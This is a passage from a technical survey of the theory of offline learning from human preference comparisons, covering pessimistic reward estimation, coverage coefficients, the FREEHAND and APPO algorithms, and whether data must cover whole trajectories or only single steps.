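This is the estimated value minus a penalty for poor coverage. The formula leaves out the length limit on the weights, so it can be lower than the true minimum, but the guarantee below holds in either case.

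For the four-action bandit, we set v = 0, λ = 0 and f = 5/√n, and drop the unused third feature. With these choices, the ellipsoid contains the true weights about 98% of the time for large n. The radius in Lemma 3.1 would be much larger because of the slope constant. We again suppose that the single answer wrongly favours a₂.

| Action | True reward | Estimated reward | Lowest value, n = 100 | Lowest value, n = 10,000 |
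|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −0.9 | 1.46 | −3.56 | −3.54 |
| a₂ | −1 | 1.36 | −3.64 | −3.64 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.05 |

With 100 comparisons the algorithm picks a₃ and loses 0.1. With 10,000 it picks a₄, the best action. The penalty on a₁ and a₂ stays near 5 for every n, because f shrinks as 1/√n while the norm of their features grows as √n.

No comparison includes a₄, so its per-step coverage coefficient is infinite. But a₄ differs from a₃ by the same feature vector as a₁ does from a₂, so the n − 1 comparisons of a₁ and a₂ are informative about both differences. The norm for a₄ is √(n/(n − 1)), which is almost exactly 1. (The paper omits the square root.) The pessimistic policy loses at most C·log(1/δ)/√n on this bandit with probability at least 1 − δ (Theorem 3.9, second half).

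### The guarantee and its proof

Theorem 3.2 covers any bandit with linear rewards. For any λ > 0 and any v, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ C · √( κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n + λB² ) · ‖z_{π⋆}‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}.

The square root is the estimation error from Lemma 3.1, which falls as people make more comparisons. The remaining factor is the linear coverage coefficient, which is larger when the comparisons cover the direction from the reference vector to the best policy's mean features less well. In the earlier robot example, where few comparisons are about spills, the coefficient is about ten times larger if that direction is one spill than if it is one fast step, so the guarantee is about ten times weaker.

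To prove the theorem, write J′(π) = J(π) − θ⋆·v for the true value measured from the reference. The policy error is then

[J′(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆)] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J′(π̂)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ maximises Ĵ. The last is at most zero because the ellipsoid contains θ⋆, and the lowest value of π̂ over the ellipsoid can't exceed its value at θ⋆. This leaves

J′(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆) = (θ⋆ − θ̂)·z_{π⋆} + f · ‖z_{π⋆}‖_{M⁻¹} ≤ 2f · ‖z_{π⋆}‖_{M⁻¹},

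where the last step applies Cauchy-Schwarz to the product. The constant C absorbs the factor of 2.

For the greedy policy, the same argument leaves an extra term, the amount by which the estimate overstates the value of the selected policy. This term can be as large as f times the norm for that policy. In the four-action bandit, that product is about 5 for a₁ at every n, so the bound never becomes useful. Pessimism removes the term, so the data need to cover only π⋆.

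The proof also works with any other policy in place of π⋆. If the comparisons cover the best policy badly but a slightly worse policy well, the algorithm does nearly as well as the slightly worse one.

Because the coefficient uses the mean feature vector, uncertainties in different states can cancel. Suppose two prompts are equally likely and a policy's responses to them have features (1, 1) and (1, −1). With the robot's matrix, diag(0.99, 0.01), and v = 0, each response has a norm of 10.05, but their mean, (1, 0), has a norm of only 1.005. An algorithm that penalised each response separately would subtract ten times as much. But using the mean prevents the learner from choosing the best response to each prompt independently, because the penalty depends on all the responses together.

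For whole trajectories, a policy's mean feature vector is the sum of the features along a trajectory, averaged over the trajectories the policy produces. To compute it, the learner must know the probabilities of moving from each state to the next. When these are known, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, using the slope constant for trajectories, which grows exponentially with the horizon. They give no pessimistic algorithm for comparisons in which people judge single actions by the return that optimal behaviour would bring afterwards. Pessimism needs a lower bound on the value of every policy, and these comparisons give a confidence set only for the value of behaving optimally.

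### The reference vector

Zhu and colleagues explain v with a single state and two actions, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so Σ = diag(0, 1). If v = 0, the coverage coefficient of the first action is

√( 1/λ + 1/(1 + λ) ),

which is 10 for λ = 0.01, 100 for λ = 0.0001, and unbounded as λ goes to zero. But the comparisons contain everything needed to choose between the actions. Both have a first feature of 1, so its unknown weight adds the same amount to both rewards. With v = (1, 0), the vector to cover becomes (0, 1), and the coefficient is 1/√(1 + λ), which never exceeds 1.

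Zhu and colleagues state that subtracting a constant vector v from the features leaves the induced policy unchanged. This is correct for the greedy policy, but v also changes the pessimistic penalty, so it can change which policy the algorithm returns. As a rule of thumb, they recommend setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. In their four-action bandit, that is the feature vector of a₂, which appears in every comparison. With this v and 10,000 comparisons, the lowest values are 0.05 for a₁, 0 for a₂, −6.36 for a₃ and −6.26 for a₄. The algorithm picks a₁ and loses 1, as it would even if the single answer had correctly favoured a₃.

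This doesn't contradict Theorem 3.2. The coverage coefficient of a₄ is now about 100, and the bound on the loss is about 10, which is too large to rule out any possible loss. The pessimistic value of a policy is the improvement over the reference that the data can guarantee. The data guarantee that a₁ is slightly better than a₂, but only one answer bears on whether a₄ is better than a₂. To be useful, a reference therefore needs comparisons that connect it to good policies, not just many appearances in the data.

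### No algorithm can do much better

Theorem 3.10 gives a matching lower bound. Consider all bandits whose coverage coefficient, with v = 0 and λ = 0, is at most Λ. If d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n ≥ CdΛ², then for some choice of features every algorithm has an expected loss of at least

C · Λ · √(d/n)

on at least one of these bandits, where the constants C may differ.

The proof uses d/3 states with three actions each. In every state, a₃ has reward 0 and a₂ has reward 1/d + Δ, while a₁ is either better or worse than a₂ by Δ. Only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve a₁, which is 6n/(dΛ²) per state. With d = 30 features, Λ = 10 and n = 10,000 comparisons, that is 20 per state. This is too few to detect a gap much smaller than Λ√(d/n). If Δ is about this size, the learner must guess in many states, and each wrong guess lowers the reward by Δ.

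The upper and lower bounds depend on Λ, d and n in the same way, so no algorithm can improve on pessimism by more than a constant factor in the worst case. But this construction uses small rewards, so it doesn't show that the slope constant in Theorem 3.2 is unavoidable. The proof also requires Δ < 1/(6d) to keep the weights within their limit, so it needs n of order d³Λ² instead of the stated dΛ².

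*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) extends this work with a lower bound for every method that learns only from comparisons of responses sampled from a fixed base policy. This bound also depends on coverage and dimension.

### Neural networks and changing features

The ellipsoid requires features that stay fixed. When developers train a whole neural network as the reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, the features change during training, so the parameters consistent with the answers no longer form an ellipsoid. Finding the worst of those parameters for every policy is then impractical. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge both problems and leave confidence bounds for slowly changing features to future work.

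They reply that developers can approximate pessimism, either with existing offline algorithms or by penalising the policy for moving away from the original model. InstructGPT's training included such a penalty, which they argue keeps the policy within the coverage of the data. This is a reason to expect the penalty to help, but not a guarantee. Suppose the original policy in the four-action bandit picks each action with probability 1/4. The penalty for moving towards a₁ is then the same as for moving towards a₄, and a₁ still has the higher estimate.

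The true reward may not be linear in the fixed features. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* analyses linear reward fitting without pessimism and finds that this mismatch adds a constant term to the error bound, and more comparisons cannot reduce that term.

One compromise is to train the network first and apply the ellipsoid only to its last layer. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) does this for language models with 7 billion parameters. The reward is linear in the last-layer weights, so the minimum has the same closed form as before, and v is the mean feature vector of a set of acceptable reference responses. GPT-4 and human labellers compared the method's responses with those of PPO, the standard optimiser. The method won 75% of the comparisons and lost 18%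 on a summarisation dataset, and won 31% and lost 20% on a dialogue dataset. Part of the gain came from the reference responses. When PPO was given the same references, the method won 55% of the summarisation comparisons and lost 39%.

The supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves a constant error. Zhang and colleagues also build their matrix from the features of individual responses, whereas the linear theory uses differences between compared responses. In the earlier example where nobody compares a film with a book, their matrix would show good coverage of both groups even though no comparison connects them.

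In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train the reward model to discard features irrelevant to preferences. They then penalise responses whose remaining features lie far from those of the original fine-tuned model's responses, scaling distance by the spread of the original responses. They prove that this is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in that feature space. Here too, the penalty uses the spread of responses instead of the spread of differences between compared responses.

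*Iterative Data Smoothing* avoids confidence sets. After each pass through the data, it moves every recorded answer part of the way towards the model's current prediction. For pairs with many comparisons, the predictions approach the true preference probabilities before the labels change much, while for rare pairs the labels drift towards 1/2 and the estimated differences stay near zero. In tests with 60 comparisons of 10 or 20 actions, run with only one random seed, Zhu and colleagues found that smoothing led to the best action, while both the greedy and the pessimistic policies did poorly. They suggest that pessimism failed because the test put no limit on rewards. Smoothing would not fix the four-action bandit. If the single answer favours a₂, the first weight ends slightly above zero, and a₁ still ranks above a₄.

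Most practical work on pessimism in language models has used ensembles, according to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026). Developers train several reward models and lower the reward where the models disagree. The paper proposes a reward model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty estimate from each candidate response's reward before selecting the best. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adds pessimism to a method that fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

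Pessimism isn't always necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves guarantees for optimising the estimate directly when the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Theorem 3.9, by contrast, concerns a policy that maximises the estimated reward alone.

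## General reward models: covering one target policy

The ellipsoid used in the linear case requires fixed features. FREEHAND, an algorithm from Zhan and colleagues, instead uses a confidence set that can be defined for any class of reward models, including neural networks. The set contains every model that assigns the recorded answers nearly as high a probability as the best-fitting model does. As in the linear case, the data need to cover only one target policy.

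### The algorithm

The data consist of n pairs of trajectories with one answer each. One trajectory in each pair comes from a distribution μ₀ and the other, independently, from μ₁. For now, we assume the learner knows the probabilities of moving between states. J(π; r) is the value of policy π under reward model r, and μ_ref is a reference distribution of trajectories. FREEHAND has three steps.

1. Fit a reward model r̂ by maximum likelihood.
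2. Keep every model in the class whose log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of that of r̂.
3. For each policy π, find the lowest value over the remaining models of J(π; r) minus the average return under μ_ref. Return the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

Suppose three routes, A, B and C, have returns between 0 and 3. A hundred people compare B with C, 73 of them prefer B, and nobody compares A with anything. The best fit puts B's return 0.99 above C's. With ζ = 3, step 2 keeps every model that puts B's return between 0.46 and 1.57 above C's, whatever return it gives A. If the reference is route C, B's lead over it is at least 0.46 in every model that step 2 keeps. A's lead can be as low as −2.54, because A's return could be 0 while C's is 2.54. FREEHAND therefore picks B, even if r̂ ranks A first.

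Subtracting the reference removes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined, as the vector v does in the linear algorithm. Without this subtraction, the worst case would be far too low. For example, if the data establish only that one trajectory's return is 1 higher than another's, returns of 1 and 0 fit as well as the true returns of 9 and 8. Subtracting the lower return from the higher gives 1 in both cases.

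Since the reward may depend on the whole trajectory, the best action may depend on the full history so far, not just the current state. Step 3 therefore searches over policies that can use that history.

### Bracketing numbers

A larger class of reward models is more likely to contain a wrong model that fits the answers by chance. The bracketing number measures the size of a class, even an infinite one, by counting groups of models that make nearly the same predictions.

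An ε-bracket consists of a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each answer, for every pair of trajectories. For each pair, the gaps between the bounds for the two answers add up to at most ε. A reward model belongs to the bracket if all its predicted probabilities lie between the bounds. The bracketing number 𝒩(ε) is the smallest number of brackets that together contain every model in the class. For a finite class, 𝒩(ε) is at most the number of models.

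Suppose a linear reward model has d weights, each between −2 and 2, and the absolute values of the entries in any feature difference add up to at most 1. If we divide each weight's range into intervals of length 2ε, two weight vectors in the same intervals give predicted return differences at most 2ε apart. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the probability of each answer differs by at most ε/2. This gives (2/ε)ᵈ brackets, and the logarithm of that number is d·log(2/ε), which is 99 for 10 weights and ε = 1/10,000. In general, if trajectory features have length at most R and weights have length at most B, log 𝒩(ε) is at most of order d·log(BR/ε).

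The guarantee depends on the logarithm of the number of models, so squaring that number only doubles the logarithm. For a neural network with p parameters, a similar grid argument gives a factor of p times a logarithm. The bound is then too loose to be useful when the network has more parameters than there are comparisons, as is usual for language models.

### The preference coverage coefficient

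For a reward model r, let g(τ) = r⋆(τ) − r(τ) be the amount by which it underestimates the return of trajectory τ. The preference coverage coefficient of a target policy π, written C_pref, is the largest value over all models in the class of

( E_π[g] − E_ref[g] ) / √( E[(g(τ₀) − g(τ₁))²] ),

or zero if no model gives a positive value. The numerator is the amount by which the model underestimates the target's lead over the reference. The denominator is the root-mean-square error of its predicted return differences on pairs from the data. If some model predicts every difference in the data correctly but undervalues the target, the coefficient is infinite.

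When μ_ref = μ₁, the coefficient is at most the square root of the whole-trajectory coverage coefficient. The numerator is then the average of g(τ₀) − g(τ₁) over pairs with τ₀ drawn from the target policy and τ₁ from μ₁. The square of this average is at most the average of the squared differences, and each pair is at most the whole-trajectory coefficient times as likely under this distribution as in the data.

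The preference coefficient can be far smaller when the reward class is simple. In the earlier example, a fair coin picks the robot's action at each of H steps in the data, and the target always goes fast. Here the data distribution also serves as the reference. If only the reward per fast step is unknown, an error of δ in that reward gives a numerator of δH/2 and a denominator of δ√(H/2), so C_pref² = H/2. If the return can be any function of the trajectory, direct calculation gives C_pref² = (2ᴴ − 1)/2.

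| Steps | Whole-trajectory coefficient | C_pref², any function of the trajectory | C_pref², one unknown weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 7.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 511.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,287.5 | 10 |

If rewards are linear and the coefficient's denominator is an average over the actual comparisons, the coefficient is at most the linear coverage coefficient, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. FREEHAND's guarantee then matches the linear pessimistic algorithm's up to logarithmic factors.

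The coefficient is zero when the target policy produces the reference distribution, because the two averages in the numerator cancel. The guarantee below then implies that the learned policy is at least as good as the reference, however few comparisons people make. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend μ₁ or μ₀ as the reference, so that the learned policy is no worse than the behaviour in the data. Replacing the exact average under μ₁ with an average over the recorded trajectories adds an error of order √(log(1/δ)/n).

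*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) uses the same coefficient for language models, with a prompt as the state and a response in place of the trajectory.

### The guarantee and its proof

Theorem 1 assumes that the true reward is in the class and that all returns lie between 0 and r_max. If ζ is a suitable constant times log(𝒩(1/n)/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_tar) − J(π̂) ≤ C_pref · κ · √( c · log(𝒩(1/n)/δ) / n ),

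where π_tar is the target policy, c is an unspecified constant, and κ is the slope constant for return differences between −r_max and r_max. As in the linear case, the bound holds for every target policy at once.

Zhan and colleagues begin the proof of the theorem by showing that step 2 keeps the true reward. They divide the likelihood of the answers under any fixed wrong model by their likelihood under the true one. This ratio averages 1 over the randomness in people's answers, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/p with probability at most p. Applying this to the upper bound of each bracket, with p equal to δ divided by a multiple of 𝒩, shows that it is unlikely that any model fits the answers better than the true one by more than ζ.

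By a related argument, every model kept in step 2 predicts the answer probabilities with mean squared error at most of order log(𝒩/δ)/n on pairs from the data. An error in a return difference is at most κ times the resulting error in probability, so the mean squared error in return differences is at most of order κ²·log(𝒩/δ)/n.

The last part of the proof is the same as in the linear case and shows that the policy error is at most the amount by which the worst-case model underestimates the target's lead. By the definition of the coverage coefficient, this amount is at most C_pref times the root-mean-square error on the data.

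Zhan and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that some dependence on whole-trajectory coverage is unavoidable in general. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that covering one policy may not be enough when the objective is a nonlinear function of the trajectory's outcome, and introduces further measures of complexity.

### How many comparisons

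For a finite class of M models, following the proof with explicit constants gives a sufficient number of comparisons for a policy error of at most ε:

n = 3 · C_pref² · κ² · log(2M/δ) / ε².

If the four-step robot earns a reward of 0.5 per fast step, its returns lie between 0 and 2 and κ is 9.5. When the class contains a million models that differ only in the reward per fast step, C_pref² = 2. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 953,000 comparisons.

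| Change to the example | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| None | 953,000 |
| Tolerated error of 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 238,000 |
| 10¹² models instead of 10⁶ | 1.70 million |
| C_pref² of 7.5, the value for unrestricted returns | 3.57 million |
| Returns up to 4 instead of 2 | 33.7 million |

Doubling the range of returns has by far the largest effect, because κ grows exponentially with the range. Like the linear bounds, this bound is very loose. The usual large-sample formula gives about 1,100 comparisons for estimating the always-fast policy's lead over the data with a standard error of 0.1. The theorem is more useful for showing how the number of comparisons needed changes with coverage and class size than for deciding how many to collect.

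### Unknown transitions

If the learner doesn't know how actions change the state, it can also fit a transition model for each step by maximum likelihood and keep every model with nearly the highest likelihood. It then evaluates each policy under the worst combination of reward and transitions. Theorem 4 adds a second term to the bound:

H · r_max · C_P · √( c · log(H·𝒩_P(1/n)/δ) / n ).

Here 𝒩_P is the largest bracketing number of the transition classes, which must contain the true transitions. C_P is the largest ratio of a transition model's average error under the target policy to its root-mean-square error on the data.

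The proof replaces the true transitions with the model's, one step at a time. Each replacement changes the value by at most r_max times the average error at that step, and there are H steps, which is why the term contains H. For this part, the data need to cover only single steps, even if the reward depends on the whole trajectory. The slope constant is absent because the recordings show transitions directly, while rewards must be inferred from yes-or-no answers.

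The new term doesn't vanish when the target is the reference, so the learned policy may be worse than the data by up to this amount. Learning a transition model requires no human labels, so the learner can reduce the error by collecting more unlabelled trajectories.

### Making the planning step practical

Step 3 of FREEHAND is computationally hard in general because each candidate policy requires a search through the confidence set, which has no simple shape for neural networks. For linear rewards, the inner minimum is easy to compute, and *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) uses it with a reference policy in the same way. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) points out that another method with a single-policy guarantee has a similar problem, because developers cannot compute its uncertainty bonus faithfully for large language models.

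Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty. The reward model is trained to reduce the policy's lead over the reference, but is penalized for making the recorded answers less probable. The learner alternates between gradient steps that improve the policy and steps that make the reward model less favourable to it. This is feasible with neural networks, but Theorem 1 assumes an exact solution to the original problem, which alternating gradient steps may not find.

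Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee for a game of this kind. They note that a likelihood penalty with no tuned multiplier does not ensure statistical efficiency. Their algorithm, APPO, instead fits r̂ once and then penalises a reward model r by

E | [r(τ₀) − r(τ₁)] − [r̂(τ₀) − r̂(τ₁)] |,

the average change in predicted return differences on pairs from the data. If the penalty's weight is at least the policy's whole-trajectory coverage coefficient, the reward model cannot gain by moving away from r̂, because any reduction in the policy's lead costs at least as much in penalty. For a badly covered policy, it can greatly reduce the lead at little cost. The game thus produces pessimism without a confidence set, and the penalty requires no further human answers.

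Evaluating a policy's lead normally requires running the policy. APPO avoids this by searching over action-value functions, which give the expected future return of an action in a state. Given a policy and a transition model, each such function determines a reward. The policy's lead is then the average value of its own actions minus the value of the recorded actions, both in the recorded states. Kang and Oh prove a sample complexity bound assuming whole-trajectory coverage. In continuous control tasks, APPO performed comparably to existing methods.

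Kim, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, turn comparisons into linear constraints on the reward, which standard solvers can handle, instead of using maximum likelihood or the Bradley-Terry model. They prove a guarantee for predicting comparisons of new trajectory pairs. Because they don't assume a model of human choice, their method avoids the errors a wrong model would cause. But without such a model, one cannot infer how much better a trajectory is from the share of people who prefer it.

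### Generating extra comparisons

*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tries to reduce the number of human answers instead. It trains three reward models on 100 labelled pairs and a set of transition models on unlabelled recordings. The transition models generate new trajectories, and the reward models label pairs of them. LEASE keeps a pair only if the three reward models nearly agree and their average predicted probability for the chosen answer is above 0.85 or 0.95, depending on the task. It then retrains the reward models on the original pairs and the generated pairs it kept, and applies an existing offline algorithm, CQL or IQL.

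Generated labels contain no new information about what people want. If the 100 answers don't establish how bad a spill is, labels from a model trained on those answers can't either. Liu and colleagues' bound on the reward model's prediction loss includes the share of wrong labels times the largest possible loss, and generating more pairs does not reduce this term. On three robot-hand datasets, selection raised the accuracy of the generated labels from 85.4% to 87.4%, so about one in eight was still wrong.

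They also state a bound on how much worse the learned policy can be than the policy that collected the data. For n comparisons of segments with L steps, the part due to reward error is

(1 + C_R)/(1 − γ) · [ √( 4C·log(𝒩(1/n)/δ)/(nL²) ) + √( 4R_max²·log(1/δ)/(nL) ) ],

where γ is the discount factor, C is a constant, and R_max limits the reward per step. C_R is the ratio of the reward model's average error under the learned policy to its average error on the data. A separate term covers the loss due to the offline algorithm itself.

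The proof of this bound is wrong, although the bound appears better than Theorem 1 of Zhan and colleagues because it has no slope constant and improves with longer segments. The proof relies on Proposition 3, under which the average error of the learned per-step reward goes to zero as n grows. Suppose the learned reward is 0.1 too high at every step. All return differences between segments of equal length are still correct, so no number of comparisons can reveal the error, and its average stays at 0.1. The proof mistakenly adds the errors of the two segments, although comparisons give information only about their difference. It also uses 1/4 as the smallest slope of the sigmoid when it is the largest, which is why the bound has no slope constant.

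The experiments don't depend on this proof. Liu and colleagues tested LEASE on six simulated locomotion datasets with human labels and six robot-hand datasets with labels computed from the true reward. In the average scores below, 0 represents a random policy's performance and 100 an expert's.

| Tasks and offline algorithm | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels plus generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
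| Locomotion, CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| Locomotion, IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Robot hand, CQL | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

Generated pairs helped on average in all four settings, but with IQL on locomotion they closed less than a tenth of the gap to the 2,000-label score. The 2,000-label scores come from another team's code, with different networks and settings. When Liu and colleagues ran that code with 100 labels and CQL, it scored 62.8 on locomotion, so part of LEASE's advantage over the 59.4 in the table may reflect the weaker baseline. With only 20 labels, LEASE scored 63.6 on locomotion with CQL. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's rewards being simple enough for a model to learn from a few labels.

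## Whether the data must cover whole trajectories or only single steps

The preference coverage coefficient in FREEHAND's guarantee can grow exponentially with the horizon H, so a long task could need more comparisons than people could make. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering single steps is sometimes not enough, however many comparisons people make. Jia and colleagues prove that single-step coverage is enough, up to a factor polynomial in H. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about how the actions within a recorded trajectory depend on each other.

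### A two-step example

Suppose an episode has two steps. The first action is a₁ or a₂, the second is b₁ or b₂, and the state never changes. The return is the sum of the two actions' rewards. Half the recordings contain (a₁, b₁) and half contain (a₂, b₂). The target policy takes (a₁, b₂). As in the earlier example of fast-then-slow and slow-then-fast recordings, the target's per-step coverage coefficient is 2, but no recording contains both of its actions.

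One possible reward function, A, gives 1 each to actions a₁ and b₂ and 0 to the other actions. Another, B, gives 1 each to a₂ and b₁ and 0 to the others.

| Trajectory | Share of the recordings | Share if the actions are independent | Return under A | Return under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a₁, b₁) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| (a₁, b₂), the target | 0 | 1/4 | 2 | 0 |
| (a₂, b₁) | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 |
| (a₂, b₂) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

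Both recorded trajectories have a return of 1 under either reward, so people are equally likely to prefer each. The target is the best trajectory under A and the worst under B, but more answers would not help determine which it is. Exact scores for the recordings would not help either. They would show only that the two missing trajectories have the same average return as the two recorded ones, because each pair contains every action once.

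Now suppose a fair coin picks each action independently. Every action is as frequent as before, so the per-step coefficient is still 2, but all four trajectories appear. Comparing (a₁, b₂) with (a₁, b₁) shows directly whether b₂ is better than b₁. A standard bound on the error of a likelihood test shows that 22 comparisons of random pairs are enough to tell reward A from reward B with 95% probability.

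The example works only if the state after the first step does not record which action was taken. If it did, the original data would contain no case of b₂ in the state that follows a₁, and the per-step coefficient would be infinite, correctly revealing the problem.

### When per-step coverage is not enough

Zhan and colleagues state in Proposition 2 that the whole-trajectory coefficient can be Cᴴ when the per-step coefficient is C. They state that an environment, target policy and data distribution with these coefficients exist for any C ≥ 1, any horizon H, any number of states and any number of actions from two up. But their printed proof constructs data in which the target's trajectory never appears, which makes the whole-trajectory coefficient infinite. The coefficient is exactly Cᴴ if the target's action instead appears in the data with probability 1/C at each step, independently of the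 other steps.

Learning may be impossible when the target's trajectory never appears in the data, as in the two-step example. When the actions are independent, Cᴴ can be enormous even though learning is fairly easy, provided that the return is a sum of per-step rewards. A large gap between the two coefficients therefore does not by itself show that the data are inadequate.

Theorem 2 is a lower bound on the policy error. The target is the best policy, the reward is a sum of per-step rewards, and the learner knows the distribution μ₁ of the second trajectory in each pair. For any C > 1 and H ≥ 2, there is a μ₁ for which every learner has an expected loss of at least a constant times

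min(C − 1, 1)

on some environment and some distribution μ₀ of the first trajectory, with a per-step coefficient of at most C. The number of comparisons n does not appear in the bound.

For C ≥ 2, the proof uses one state and two actions, with μ₀ = μ₁. Every recorded trajectory takes the usual action at all steps except one, which is the second-to-last step with probability 1/C and the last step otherwise. One reward function gives 1 for the usual action at each of the last two steps, and the other gives 1 for the unusual action at each of those steps. Under both functions, every recorded trajectory has a return of 1. With C = 2 and H = 2, this is the two-step example with different labels.

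Any policy's values under the two rewards add up to 2, while the best policy for each reward earns 2. The learner's losses under the two rewards therefore add up to 2, so it must lose at least 1 under one of them. The paper's general inequality gives 1/2. For C between 1 and 2, the proof adds a second starting state in which the data show the best behaviour. The environment starts in the original one with probability C − 1, so the guaranteed loss shrinks with C − 1.

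Zhan and colleagues conclude that trajectory feedback is intrinsically harder to learn from than step feedback. This holds in their construction, because a learner who saw each step's reward would know all the relevant rewards after seeing both kinds of recorded trajectory.

Theorem 3 is about the whole-trajectory coefficient. The target is again the best policy and the learner again knows μ₁, but the reward may now depend on the whole trajectory. For any C > 1 and H ≥ 1, there is a μ₁ for which every learner has an expected loss of at least a constant times

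min( C − 1, √((C − 1)/n) )

on some environment with a whole-trajectory coefficient of at most C. (For C ≥ 2, the proof has 1/2 in place of the first term.)

For C ≥ 2, the data contain only two trajectories. One takes the first action at every step and has probability 1/C, and the other takes the second action at every step. The first has a return of 1/2 + x or 1/2 − x, and every other trajectory has a return of 1/2. At most a fraction 2/C of the comparisons involve both recorded trajectories, and only those comparisons help determine the sign of x. Detecting a difference of ε therefore takes on the order of C/ε² comparisons.

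Zhan and colleagues cite Theorem 3 as evidence that a bound must depend on the whole-trajectory coefficient. But the first action also has probability 1/C at each step, so the per-step coefficient in the construction is C too. A bound proportional to the per-step coefficient would therefore be consistent with the theorem, which also covers H = 1, where the two coefficients are the same.

### When per-step coverage is enough

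Jia and colleagues begin with data that include the total reward of each trajectory. One policy produces all the recordings, and it is Markov, meaning that the probability of an action depends only on the current state and the step. The reward is a sum of per-step rewards and belongs to a finite class 𝓡, and all returns lie between 0 and 1. If r̂ is the model in the class with the smallest squared error on the recorded totals, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

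|J(π; r̂) − J(π)| ≤ c · H^{3/2} · √( C(π) · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n ),

where C(π) is the per-step coefficient of π and c is an unspecified constant.

This lets the learner use an offline algorithm designed for step rewards. The learner fits r̂ on half of the recordings, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards on the other half, and runs the algorithm on the result. The loss is at most the algorithm's own error plus a term like the one above, with the largest coefficient among the policies the algorithm might return.

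The main difficulty in the proof is that errors can cancel. Let f be the true reward of a step minus its predicted reward, and let f(τ) be the sum of f over the steps of a trajectory τ. f(τ) can be 0 on every recorded trajectory because an error of +1 at one step always comes with an error of −1 at another. A different policy might take the first step and avoid the second, as the target does in the two-step example.

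The change-of-measure lemma rules out this kind of cancellation when the data come from a Markov policy μ. For any Markov policy π with per-step coefficient C,

E_π[f(τ)²] ≤ c · H³ · C · E_μ[f(τ)²].

The proof has four steps.

1. Consider a state s that the data often visit at step h. Under a Markov policy, what happens after s does not depend on how the trajectory got there, so the data mix prefixes (the parts before s) with suffixes (the parts from s onwards). If the errors summed over suffixes varied widely, no prefix could cancel them all, and many complete trajectories would have a large total error. A small total error therefore means that most prefixes leading to s have about the same sum, which we call b(s), and most suffixes have a sum of about −b(s).
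2. Next, consider a step that takes action a in s and leads to s′. A typical prefix before the step adds b(s), and a typical suffix after it adds −b(s′). For the total to be small, f(s, a) must be close to b(s′) − b(s).
3. The data rarely include steps that violate this condition. Since π takes any given step at most C times as often as μ does, it also takes these steps rarely. Adding the probabilities over the H steps gives a factor of HC.
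4. On a trajectory with no such steps, the differences b(s′) − b(s) cancel in the sum, leaving only the ends, which are zero. The remaining discrepancies are at most 5η per step, where η is the tolerance used to define "close", so the total error is at most 5Hη.

The factor H³ comes from the factor of H in step 3 and the square of the factor of H in step 4.

The constant in the lemma's proof is 7,425. In the earlier example, where the target always goes fast and a fair coin decides each step in the data, the per-step coefficient is 2 and the whole-trajectory coefficient is 2ᴴ. The lemma shows that exponential growth is unnecessary, but its bound of 7,425 · H³ · 2 is larger than 2ᴴ for horizons shorter than 29.

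### A shorter proof with a smaller factor

*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) improves the lemma. Policy error depends on the average of f(τ) under a policy, so it is enough to bound the square of that average instead of the average of f(τ)².

Let V(s) be the average sum of f from state s onwards when μ picks the actions, with V = 0 after the last step. Define

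F_h = f(s_h, a_h) + V(s_{h+1}) − V(s_h),

which is the amount by which step h changes the expected total. Adding these amounts gives f(τ) = V(s₁) + F₁ + … + F_H. Under μ, each F_h has mean zero in every state. Because μ is Markov, the mean is still zero if we also know everything that happened earlier, so the F_h are uncorrelated. If all episodes start in the same state, it follows that

E_μ[f(τ)²] = V(s₁)² + E_μ[F₁²] + … + E_μ[F_H²].

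All the terms on the right are squares, so if the total error is small, each term is small. But in the correlated two-step data, F₁ and F₂ can cancel exactly, so that their sum is zero even though neither is zero.

It remains to change the policy. For a quantity with mean zero under μ, the square of its average under π is at most its mean square under μ times the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions. This divergence is the average squared probability ratio under μ, minus 1, and here it is at most C − 1 at each step. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

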